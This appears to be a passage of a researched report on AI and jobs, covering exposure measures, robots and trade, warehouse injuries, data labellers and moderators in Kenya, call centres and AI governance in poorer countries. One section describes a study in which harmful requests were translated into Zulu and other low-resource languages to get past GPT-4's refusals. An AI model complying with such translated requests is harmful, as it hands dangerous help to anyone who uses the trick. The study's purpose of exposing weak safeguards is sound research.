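Manning and Aguirre also estimated how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs. Their index of adaptive capacity combines workers' savings, how easily their skills transfer to other occupations, how many jobs there are where they live, and how many of them are under 55. A score of 14 means the average worker in an occupation is better able to cope than 14% of American workers. The table combines some of their results with the Bureau's pay figures.

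| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | $177,770 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | $192,160 |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | $49,350 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | $39,460 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | $46,420 |

Marketing managers and secretaries are almost equally exposed to AI, but a secretary who lost her job would probably have a much harder time. Manning and Aguirre combine exposure (E) and adaptive capacity (A, on a scale from 0 to 1) into a vulnerability score, which they use to shade a chart:

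V = √[(1 − A) × E]

Using each group's averages, V is about 0.58 for office and administrative support and 0.33 for professionals and managers. But there are more than three times as many professionals and managers, so even a small percentage of job losses among them could affect a lot of people.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical workers, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Manning and Aguirre put this group at 3.3 million in another version of the study, so its size is uncertain. The adaptive capacity index gives its four components equal weight for simplicity, and researchers disagree about whether education protects people who lose their jobs. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that wages fell by 20% for graduates who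 lost their jobs and by only 3% for high-school dropouts, perhaps because graduates had more to lose. However, a Swedish study found smaller losses among more educated workers.

The most vulnerable clerical workers are slightly less common where people build AI. They make up 2.9% of workers in San Jose and 3.4% in San Francisco, compared with 3.9% across American towns and cities. The difference seems too small to explain why AI researchers would overlook them, and most researchers deal with a department secretary or receptionist.

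### How the exposure score works

The scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the researchers worked at OpenAI. The team used the O*NET database, which breaks each job into tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 then labelled each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. A task is directly exposed if the model could do this through a simple chat window. It is indirectly exposed if someone would first have to build additional software, such as a tool for searching a company's records.

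The main measure counts directly exposed tasks in full and indirectly exposed tasks at half weight:

exposure = share directly exposed + 0.5 × share indirectly exposed

Suppose a claims clerk has 20 tasks. A chatbot could halve the time for 6 of them, and for 8 more if software were added. The direct share is 0.3 and the indirect share is 0.4, so her exposure is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If all 20 tasks take equally long and her employer buys the software, she would save at least 35% of her time. Her employer could then lay off some of the clerks or keep them all and process more claims, and we can't predict which from the exposure score.

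By this measure, about 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. The results depend heavily on which software is counted. In another version of *GPTs are GPTs*, the share of jobs with over half their tasks affected rises from 1.8% with the model alone to just over 46% with current and likely future software. The raters in 2023 also had to assume a model that could take in only 2,000 words at a time. Much of the software they imagined now exists, so the half weight probably understates the exposure of office work today.

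Manual work scores near zero because of how Eloundou and colleagues wrote the instructions. Raters had to imagine a worker with a laptop but without "any other physical tools or materials". In one example from the instructions, an inspector's task of cleaning or repairing faulty equipment counts as unexposed because more than half of it must be done by hand. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and slaughterers, have no exposed tasks at all. A dishwasher would still score zero even if every restaurant bought a robot that could wash dishes.

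This is a sensible way to study language models, but it can mislead people who treat the scores as a general measure of the threat from AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, transport, food preparation, factory work, construction, repair and cleaning together employed about 34% of American workers in May 2024, compared with 3.4% in computing and mathematics.

The choice of raters may also matter. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but were "not occupationally diverse", and may have misjudged unfamiliar jobs. The limited-experience explanation therefore applies to the measure itself, although the raters would have been unfamiliar with a surgeon's job as well as a roofer's. Oddly, the method also rates barbers as fairly exposed, because it takes little account of how important each task is to the job.

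Rival measures of how AI might affect jobs often disagree. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use of AI. Workers in these occupations may have the most disruption still to come, or the raters may have overestimated what AI could do in these jobs.

### Robots, imports and factory jobs

Economists have much firmer evidence about industrial robots, because robots have been in factories for decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Robots spread quickly in some industries, above all car-making, and barely at all in others, so a town with a car plant was much more affected than a town with a large hospital. In simplified form, they measured each area's exposure as:

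robot exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

If a tenth of a town's jobs were in car-making, car-making gained 20 robots per thousand workers, and the town's other industries gained none, the town's exposure would be 2 robots per thousand workers. American car-makers might have bought robots because they were already in trouble, which would make robots look more harmful than they were. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to predict which American areas would get them.

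Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. This comes to roughly 400,000 jobs lost between 1990 and 2007. The losses were greatest among manual workers in manufacturing and people without a college degree. The result may not apply everywhere, since Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found that in Germany new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots replaced.

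Chinese imports eliminated more American jobs than robots did. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson used a similar comparison of local areas and attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to competition from China. Some of the same economists later estimated that this competition eliminated 2 million or more jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local shops. Many people who lost factory jobs did not move away or find similar work, although economists had generally expected them to.

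### Warehouses, trucks and humanoid robots

AI can also harm manual workers who keep their jobs. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, analysed the injury records that companies must send to the government and found that Amazon's warehouses had 6.8 serious injuries for every 100 workers in 2021, about twice the rate at other companies' warehouses. In a 2023 survey by researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago, 41% of Amazon warehouse workers said they had been injured on the job.

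It is hard to tell how much of this is due to robots, to software that times workers, or to the speed the company demands. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, who study information systems, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. They estimated that robots reduced severe injuries by about 40% but increased less severe ones by about 77%. Robots bring the shelves to the workers, which saves them walking and heavy lifting, but the workers then repeat the same few movements much faster. In 2024, Senate committee staff reported that Amazon's researchers had connected speed with injuries and that the company had rejected changes that might have slowed the work. Amazon disputed the report.

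Driverless vehicles drew attention long before they took many jobs. A 2016 White House report estimated that they could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. In *Driverless?* (2018), the sociologist Steve Viscelli, who had worked as a truck driver for his research, looked more closely at how trucking companies operate. He estimated that about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs were at risk, and expected many new but worse-paid jobs in local driving. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020, and Aurora began hauling freight in driverless trucks in Texas in 2025. These services were still tiny in 2025 relative to a workforce of roughly two million American heavy-truck drivers.

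Humanoid robots have had less time to affect employment. In 2024 a warehouse in Georgia began paying for a few two-legged robots from Agility Robotics to move plastic containers. Conventional robots are a greater threat to jobs for now. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed a million of them, and the New York Times reported on internal documents in which managers hoped automation would let the company avoid hiring over 600,000 people by 2033. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture of its plans. If the plan works, Amazon will lay off few workers, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the effect on employment.

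Economists, labour sociologists and unions produced most of this research. The counts of conference papers suggest that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have contributed little, partly because other subjects are more convenient. A computer scientist can study a language model from her desk, while Amazon holds the detailed records of how fast people worked and who got hurt.

### Office jobs since ChatGPT

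The first measurable losses from generative AI were among freelancers. *Position* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a study of an online job market which found that, after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts for writing and coding work fell by 21% relative to posts for work that depended more on manual skills. After image generators appeared, posts for image creation fell by 17%. Freelancers are easy to study because clients can stop hiring them immediately, but they are a small and unusual part of the workforce.

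*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American employees. It found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no significant effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, but their data ended in 2024.

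Official figures show a decline in American clerical jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 18.5 million office support jobs and 2.9 million customer service representatives in May 2023 (*18.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2023*, 2024). By May 2025 there were about 4% fewer office support jobs and 10% fewer customer service representatives. The Bureau expects office support employment to keep declining until 2035. It is unclear how much of the decline AI caused, because companies have also moved call-centre work abroad and older software has been replacing clerks for decades. Each estimate also pools three years of surveys, which would blur any sudden change.

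Executives have been less cautious. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The next month Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, told staff he expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce. That September, Marc Benioff of Salesforce said AI had helped him cut customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000. Such statements are weak evidence, since companies that sell AI have a reason to exaggerate what it can do. When Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, Jassy said the reason was the company's culture and that AI was not yet a cause.

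Unemployment has not risen as Amodei feared, though his five-year window is far from over. HRD America's report on the November 2026 figures put US unemployment at 4.0%, with hiring stalled and 6,000 fewer jobs than the month before. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The count depends on what companies choose to say and leaves out people they never hired.

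Goldman Sachs found that AI was holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. It also estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the previous trend. So far, AI seems to be creating some manual work while reducing some office work, though many of the construction jobs will presumably end once the data centres are built.

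### When researchers noticed

If researchers mainly respond to threats to their own class, they should notice harms to office workers sooner than harms to factory workers. The table gives approximate dates for the United States.

| Cause of job loss | First measurable harm | Heavy research | Government attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 1990s | From about 2015 | White House report in 2016 |
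| Chinese imports | 1990s, much worse after 2000 | From about 2012 | Aid for workers displaced by trade since 1962 |
| AI in offices | 2023, among freelancers | From March 2023 | Executive order in 2023 asking for reports on AI and jobs |

Researchers took at least ten years to study the factory losses in detail. For office work, Eloundou and colleagues published their ratings four months after ChatGPT's release, before anyone had measured much harm. The self-interest explanation predicts this pattern.

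However, the difference has other causes too. The slow response to Chinese imports embarrassed economists and made them readier to look for local damage the next time. By 2023 they also had better data, including payroll records that arrive within weeks. And anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT, whereas few people outside a car plant ever saw a welding robot.

In one case, manual job loss also drew attention before it occurred. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, including many in transport and factories. By 2016, journalists and officials were worrying about truck drivers, although hardly any had lost their jobs to a machine. Self-interest doesn't explain this well, since few of those worrying drove trucks. They seem to have expected driverless trucks soon. Once chatbots could write,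 much of the attention moved to office work, which fits the explanation that attention follows the order in which AI gains capabilities.

Chinese imports give the critics a better example. Economists knew that trade would put some people out of work, but most assumed they would soon find new jobs. Paul Krugman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on trade, wrote in 2019 that he and his colleagues had given too little attention to the effects on particular industries and towns. An economist who grew up in a furniture-making town in North Carolina might have questioned the assumption sooner. But it was also standard in economic models, and students from any background would have learned it.

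Economists went on to study robots and imports for years, although neither threatened their own jobs. The timing of that work suggests that the available data influenced what they studied. Much of the research on robots used counts of robots by country and industry that Graetz and Michaels introduced to economists in 2015, and many papers on AI now reuse the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. If methodological convenience shapes research, such bursts of work should follow the release of a new dataset.

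### Why AI safety left jobs to others

Hazra and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers should make the future of work a priority. They criticize the field for concentrating on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic misuse, and suggest that the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of "human agency and economic dignity" at work. Their recommendations include support for displaced workers and royalties for people whose work companies use to train AI.

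Their paper illustrates both Cave's concern and the neglect of labour. They warn that lower-skilled workers may lose out, but their main examples are programmers, writers, artists and nurses. Royalties would help an illustrator whose pictures trained an image generator, but not a warehouse worker or most receptionists.

Self-interest is a poor explanation for why AI safety researchers neglected job loss. They write code and papers, which are among the first things language models learned to produce, so if they had been preoccupied with their own livelihoods, they should have taken up the subject early. Instead, they left it almost entirely to economists. They may have felt secure because their skills were scarce, or because they expected to be the last people AI would replace, but Steve Woolgar criticised this kind of after-the-fact explanation.

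Cause prioritisation explains the neglect better. Thousands of economists and officials already study employment, and people can recover from losing a job but not from extinction. On this reasoning, someone who wants to do the most good should leave job loss to others, whatever the class of the workers affected. The argument is weak because it assumes that others study job loss adequately, when economists seldom look beyond displaced workers' employment and pay.

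Some safety researchers have started to connect job loss with their central concern. Hazra and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kulveit and others, who argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need their labour. If AI did all the work, ordinary people might gradually lose their influence even if no machine rebelled. This argument gives safety researchers a reason to study the disappearance of work in general, but little reason to study a clerk who loses her job this year.

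Comparing the attention given to different office workers would test self-interest better than comparing offices with factories. Language models can do much of the work of both clerks and professionals, so if research followed capability alone, there should be plenty on clerks, whereas self-interest should lead to more on lawyers and programmers. Amodei named technology, finance, law and consulting in his warning. The 2023 ratings already showed that clerical workers were highly exposed, but Manning and Aguirre's analysis of how they would cope came out almost three years later. Manning had also helped produce the original ratings, so the same professional eventually noticed both groups. Researchers could test this better by counting the papers and news stories about each occupation and comparing the totals with its size and exposure.

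### What workers want AI to do

Another way to check whose interests AI serves is to ask workers which tasks they would like to hand over to it. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. Before rating from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to take over each task, the workers considered how much they enjoyed it and whether automation might cost them their jobs. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current AI could do the same tasks.

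Workers on average favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks. Their most common reason for wanting a task automated, given in 69% of cases, was to free up time for more valuable work. People in arts, design and media favoured automating only 17.1% of their tasks. Workers also tended to want more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

The team then compared these preferences with what companies were building. They used a language model to match start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor, to the tasks in the survey, and 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers would rather keep. However, the average number of start-ups per task was about the same whether or not workers wanted to keep the task. The founders therefore seem to have been indifferent to workers' preferences rather than opposed to them, as we would expect if their customers are employers.

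Programming and business analysis attracted the most start-ups, and research papers on AI agents were mostly about computing. Benchmarks are similarly concentrated on programming. Shao and colleagues also found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's Claude in late 2024 and early 2025. That comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the occupations, so the share could be low because few people work in them.

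The survey may overrepresent workers who are comfortable with technology, because the team recruited them through online platforms. Shao and colleagues note that some workers may also have hidden their real opinions for fear of losing their jobs or being watched. Workers can also want automation that hurts them in the long run. If AI takes over the half of a job that a clerk finds tedious, her employer may need half as many clerks.

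*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned the survey into a benchmark of 130 tasks in 35 occupations, based on work that people said they wanted to delegate. Reporters, for instance, wanted help checking facts against several sources, so one task is to compare water-quality records from different years, find where pollution exceeded the limits and identify the communities at risk. The best agent tested scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks, though newer models would probably do better.

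One of the agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 38.9% on these tasks but 83% on GDPval, whose designers chose tasks for their economic value. Difficulty could explain much of the gap, because Li and colleagues deliberately made their tasks harder, with conflicting documents and no credit for a partly correct chain of reasoning. On the easier half, which covers the same occupations, scores were 26 to 31 points higher. The gap therefore does not by itself show that developers have made AI better at what employers pay for than at what workers want.

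Li and colleagues also found that papers and start-ups were somewhat more common in occupations where AI performed badly, so developers are not simply avoiding the hard work that people want done. Researchers concentrated much more than start-ups on the work of computer scientists, while start-ups put more effort into customer service and financial management. Researchers may have favoured work they knew, and founders may have favoured work where they expected sales.

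Even this benchmark doesn't rely on workers' wishes alone. Li and colleagues selected occupations partly by the total wages paid in them, which favours large or well-paid ones. Both studies also leave out physical work, so they don't show what manual workers would choose. A similar survey could ask warehouse workers whether they would rather automate the lifting, the walking or the sorting, and whether they want the software that times them.

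## Harms in poorer countries

Studies of job loss mostly cover the United States and Europe, but AI also affects people in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some of them label the data that models learn from. Others work in call centres that may soon need fewer staff, or use chatbots in languages that developers have hardly tested. Critics often cite these harms as the clearest case of privileged researchers overlooking poor people. But a researcher in Boston is usually both richer than the people affected and from a different country, so we need to work out which difference matters.

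### Data labellers and content moderators

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled, for instance by marking which messages are hateful. Social media moderators do similar work, and their decisions help train the software that detects banned posts. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) identified 17 major firms that supply this labour from 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly to North American and European clients.

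The best-documented cases involve Sama, a San Francisco company that moderated Facebook posts for Meta from Nairobi. Sama fired the moderator Daniel Motaung in 2019 after he organised more than 100 colleagues. According to TIME's *Meta Accused of Human Trafficking and Union Busting in Kenya*, he and other workers first told the magazine about their trauma, and about pay as low as $1.50 an hour, in February 2022. He sued Sama and Meta that May, and about 185 other moderators later brought their own case. Meta argued that it couldn't be sued in Kenya, but lost its appeal in September 2024. AP reported at the time that the moderators were seeking $1.6 billion.

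*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) describes content moderation in Kenya using court records. Moderators first had 70 seconds to judge each post, and later 50. They earned about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for moderators in some other countries. Prices in Kenya are roughly a third of American ones, so $2.20 there buys about what $6 or $7 would in the United States, which is still far less than American moderators earned. The wage is uncertain because the workers also allege monthly pay of about 21,000 shillings ($163), or about $1 an hour for a 40-hour week.

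*Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at a Kenyan hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 moderators who sued and found severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 81% of them. The claimants volunteered for the assessment, so the worst affected may have been the most likely to take part. But even if none of the other 41 had severe PTSD, the rate among all the claimants would be 63%. It is harder to say how common PTSD is among moderators who didn't sue. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports, but said that its contracts set expectations about counselling and fair pay and that moderators could blur graphic images.

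Other data workers face similar problems. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame and then worked a second job pretending to be an AI companion. Asia developed insomnia and PTSD. He is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, better mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements.

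Workers who win better conditions may still lose their jobs. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama announced the layoffs in April 2026 after Meta ended a major contract. In November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that the company was closing down. The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, has since called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) explains the organisation's argument that workers are left to pursue a contractor while they cannot hold the company that benefits from their work to account. Sama's liquidation could make that problem worse.

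### How long researchers took to follow

Researchers had studied this kind of work before workers and journalists exposed the conditions at Sama. The sociologist Sarah Roberts began interviewing content moderators around 2010 and published *Behind the Screen* in 2019. Researchers who study how people use computers had also been writing about online piecework for years.

The main AI conferences took longer. Only 16 of the 1,770 ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted were about the treatment of data labellers. The paper by Pidoux and colleagues, written with members of the African Content Moderators Union, appeared at the ethics conference FAccT in June 2026, seven years after Motaung lost his job and four years after he went public.

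Secrecy explains part of the delay. Moderators who signed non-disclosure agreements could not safely talk to researchers, and AI developers can buy labelled data without meeting the people who label it. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* describes how Amazon's cloud customers can hire labellers through recommended vendors, apparently without Amazon checking how those vendors treat their workers. A researcher from a working-class family who buys labels this way is no more likely than other researchers to learn about the labellers' working conditions.

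The Data Workers' Inquiry tries to get round these obstacles by paying data workers to do the research. Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers in ten countries investigated their own workplaces and produced 21 works, including reports, comics and documentaries. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues explain in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that the workers chose their research questions and own what they produced. Some investigated wage theft, and others the exploitation of migrants.

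Both projects fit the limited-experience explanation, since people who had done the work helped to study it. Five of the African study's eight authors were union members who had worked for Sama or Majorel, another contractor. But experience alone was not enough, because both projects also needed money and sympathetic academics. The inquiry recruited only people already involved in organising, partly because they were better able to handle the risks. Like Frickel and Hess's approach to undone science, it will tend to miss unorganised workers.

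### Call centres and software services

Companies in rich countries have moved much of their customer support and programming to countries with lower wages. The Philippines had about 1.8 million people working in outsourced business services in 2024, and India's technology industry employs over five million. This work is unusually exposed to AI because it already reaches the customer as text, speech or code.

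*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines. Agents who could see suggestions from an AI system resolved 14% more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved by 34%. If the number of problems stayed the same, the company would need about 12% fewer agents (1 − 1/1.14). It could instead keep all of them and offer more support, since cheaper service might attract more customers.

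International organisations, including the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, have compared how exposed jobs are to AI in richer and poorer countries. The poorer group in the table is low-income countries, except in the World Bank's estimate, which covers developing countries in East Asia and the Pacific.

| Estimate | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
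|---|---|---|
| Jobs with some exposure to generative AI (ILO, 2025) | 34% | 11% |
| Jobs that generative AI could largely automate (ILO, 2023) | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Jobs exposed to AI (IMF, 2024) | 60% | 26% |
| Jobs in which AI could complement workers (World Bank, 2025) | About 30% | About 10% |

These figures can understate the risk of job loss in poorer countries, although someone who relied on them could reasonably see it as mainly a rich-country problem and give poorer countries less attention. Low-income countries have low averages because so many of their people farm. The IMF's figure for middle-income countries, which include India and the Philippines, is about 40%, and a national average doesn't show how much a city such as Manila depends on call centres. A country can also lose jobs when a foreign client automates, even if no local employer buys AI.

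As early as 2016, Chang and Huynh, economists at the International Labour Organization, estimated that 89% of salaried workers in Philippine outsourcing were at high risk of automation. The industry has since added hundreds of thousands of jobs, so the estimate was a poor guide to the following decade. However, chatbots that can hold a conversation arrived only near the end of that decade. In July 2025, India's largest technology services company, TCS, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the cause.

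Economists have studied job loss from AI in poorer countries, but AI conferences have published little about it. Researchers' distance from places like Manila can't be the main reason, because those conferences publish little about job loss anywhere, including among clerks in Ohio.

### Safety in other languages

Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model may therefore understand a Zulu request well enough to answer it, but have had little training in refusing such requests in Zulu. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* by using Google Translate to put 520 harmful English requests into other languages and to translate GPT-4's answers back. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. It complied with 79% in at least one of four languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong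 and Guarani).

Much newer models would probably refuse more of these requests. But in 2025, government safety institutes from several countries tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and still found somewhat weaker safeguards outside English.

AI researchers took up this problem quickly. Yong and colleagues published seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and another team reported similar results within days. Self-interest could explain the speed, because anyone can translate a request for help with a bomb into Zulu, including someone planning an attack in London. Convenience could also explain it, since the experiment needs only a list of requests and a translation program.

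Researchers have paid less attention to what happens to the people who speak these languages. A review of nearly 300 papers on language-model safety by Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) found that even Chinese received only about a tenth as much attention as English. Researchers would need Zulu-speaking doctors to judge whether a chatbot gives a Zulu-speaking mother bad medical advice.

Local people had already faced a similar problem on social media. Activists and researchers in Myanmar warned Facebook about hate speech in Burmese from about 2013, five years before United Nations investigators criticised the company's slow response. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, describes a later case in Ethiopia. In 2021, Facebook users accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of links with rebels. Three weeks after the first post, men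 followed him home from his university and shot him dead. His son and others are suing Meta in Kenya, alleging that its algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war.

Meareg's position as a professor didn't protect him from the danger he faced because of his ethnicity. The lawsuit alleges that Meta's systems spread hatred in his country. Pidoux and colleagues add that platforms provide little moderation for many African languages, while moderators in Africa mostly serve English-speaking markets.

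### Where the gains go

AI could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Cerutti and colleagues (2025) at the IMF estimated that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Rich countries have better infrastructure, easier access to the technology and more office work that AI can speed up.

People in poorer countries appear to use AI less. In 2025, India's share of Claude use was 0.27 times its share of the world's working-age people, according to Anthropic. The ratio was 0.2 for Nigeria and 4.6 for Singapore. These ratios probably exaggerate the gap in AI use, because they cover only Claude and people in poorer countries may use free rivals more. But a joint study by the ILO and the World Bank found that about 17 million workers in Latin America had jobs that AI could improve but lacked the digital access to benefit.

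Poorer countries can get useful products on terms that favour the supplier. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) found at least 12 publicly documented engagements between Kenya's government and technology companies since 2023, but the agreements behind many of them remain hidden. An Italian version of the investigation, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), describes KuzaBot, a Microsoft platform that sends farmers advice by text message and WhatsApp. It also let advisers from seed, fertiliser and pesticide companies send advertisements. Farmers may still be better off with KuzaBot, but outsiders cannot judge the deal if its terms are secret.

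Economists were again the first to raise this concern. Korinek and Stiglitz argued in 2021 that AI could reduce the value of poor countries' main advantage, cheap labour, while a few companies elsewhere collected most of the profits. AI safety researchers have discussed the concentration of power a lot, but they usually mean the power of a company, a government or an AI system over everyone else.

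### Who takes part in research and governance

Researchers in poorer countries are a minority in AI generally (about 17% of those in the London survey), and probably a smaller minority in AI safety. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, using a broad definition of AI safety, found that about 40% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors.

AI ethics has a similar imbalance, although its researchers write more about inclusion. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri and colleagues (2023) found that 84% of the FAccT papers they analysed used only participants from Western countries. Where participants come from is a separate issue from who the authors are, since a Kenyan author may run her experiment on Americans because they are easier to recruit online.

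The United Nations' advisory body on AI looked at seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The seven rich democracies of the G7 took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. Taking part is a crude measure, because Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and India all signed the Bletchley declaration, but their signatures don't show how much they influenced it.

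The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in the series that began at Bletchley to be held in the Global South. India centred the agenda on access, development and local languages. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, compared with 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley. Leading AI companies also voluntarily committed to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

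The summit therefore changed who endorsed the declaration and which subjects got attention more than it changed anyone's obligations. More testing could help Telugu speakers, and usage data could help economists who study outsourcing, but neither commitment covered the pay of people who label the companies' data. Even a more representative meeting had to leave some subjects out, and some safety researchers complained that this one gave too little time to catastrophic risks.

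### Nationality and class

Kenya's government has often sided with the companies that Kenyan moderators are suing. Otieno and colleagues report that President William Ruto told Sama's representatives in December 2024 that the law had changed and nobody could take them to court again. In August 2026, parliament approved amendments that make contractors such as Sama responsible for workers' claims, which in effect frees clients such as Meta from liability. James Oyange, a former moderator, complained that the government supports the technology companies when it should protect workers.

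The government has an economic reason for the bill. *Senator Clarifies His Proposed Bill* (Kenyans.co.ke) reports that its sponsor, Aaron Cheruiyot, said it would make Kenya more attractive to investors. Unemployed young Kenyans might prefer a bad moderation job to none. But the people who would do the work objected. *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* (Nderi, 2025) reports that they went to the High Court and blamed the bill on lobbying by technology companies and their contractors. If Kenya were represented at a summit, its delegates would not necessarily speak for these workers.

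The same problem could arise in research. A professor in Nairobi or Delhi has a secure job and may never have labelled an image. The table shows which of the four harms are likely to affect both her and poorer people in her country.

| Harm | Who bears it | Does a local professor share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma and low pay in data work | Labellers and moderators | Rarely |
| Loss of offshored service jobs | Call-centre staff and programmers | Mostly through her students and relatives |
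| Weak safeguards in local languages | Anyone who relies on those languages | Partly, though she can usually switch to English |
| Gains that go to rich countries | Most people in the country | Yes, for example through lack of computing power |

Recruiting more professors from poorer countries should therefore help most with languages and the distribution of gains, and least with data work, though it might help somewhat even there. Koebler writes that nearly everyone he spoke to in Kenya had worked as a data labeller or moderator or knew someone who had, while few professors in Boston could say the same. This is one journalist's impression from a few days in the country, but it suggests that professors from poorer countries can have some familiarity with data work that people of their class would otherwise lack.

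Data workers don't fit neatly into a low class. All the union members who worked with Pidoux and colleagues have university degrees, in subjects such as psychology and international relations. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator who used to teach science to university students. These workers resemble the researchers who study them in education, but not in pay or in how much they depend on an employer. A contractor can end their short contracts, and those who are migrants may have few other options. Similarly, call-centre work that counts as low-status in Ohio can be a middle-class career in Manila. The IMF economists Cucio and Hennig (2025) found that the Filipinos most exposed to AI tended to be educated, urban and relatively well paid.

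The Data Workers' Inquiry also included people in Germany, France and Spain. If they report the same problems as workers in Kenya, the type of employment probably matters more than the country. A moderator in Berlin earns much more than one in Nairobi, but she too may work for an outsourcing company under a non-disclosure agreement. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) quotes a participant who wanted companies to value moderators "like you do an engineer", which is a complaint about status within the industry.

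### Catastrophic risk and the Global South

Some African and Indian researchers reject the idea that catastrophic risk is a concern only for rich countries. Oladimeji, for example, objects to the assumption that AI safety work doesn't belong in Nigeria. Cecil Abungu, founder of the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi, makes the case at length with several colleagues in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. A pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI would cross borders, and countries with few hospitals would struggle most to contain it. Their governments also have little influence over the companies that build the most capable systems, so these countries would bear risks they had no part in accepting.

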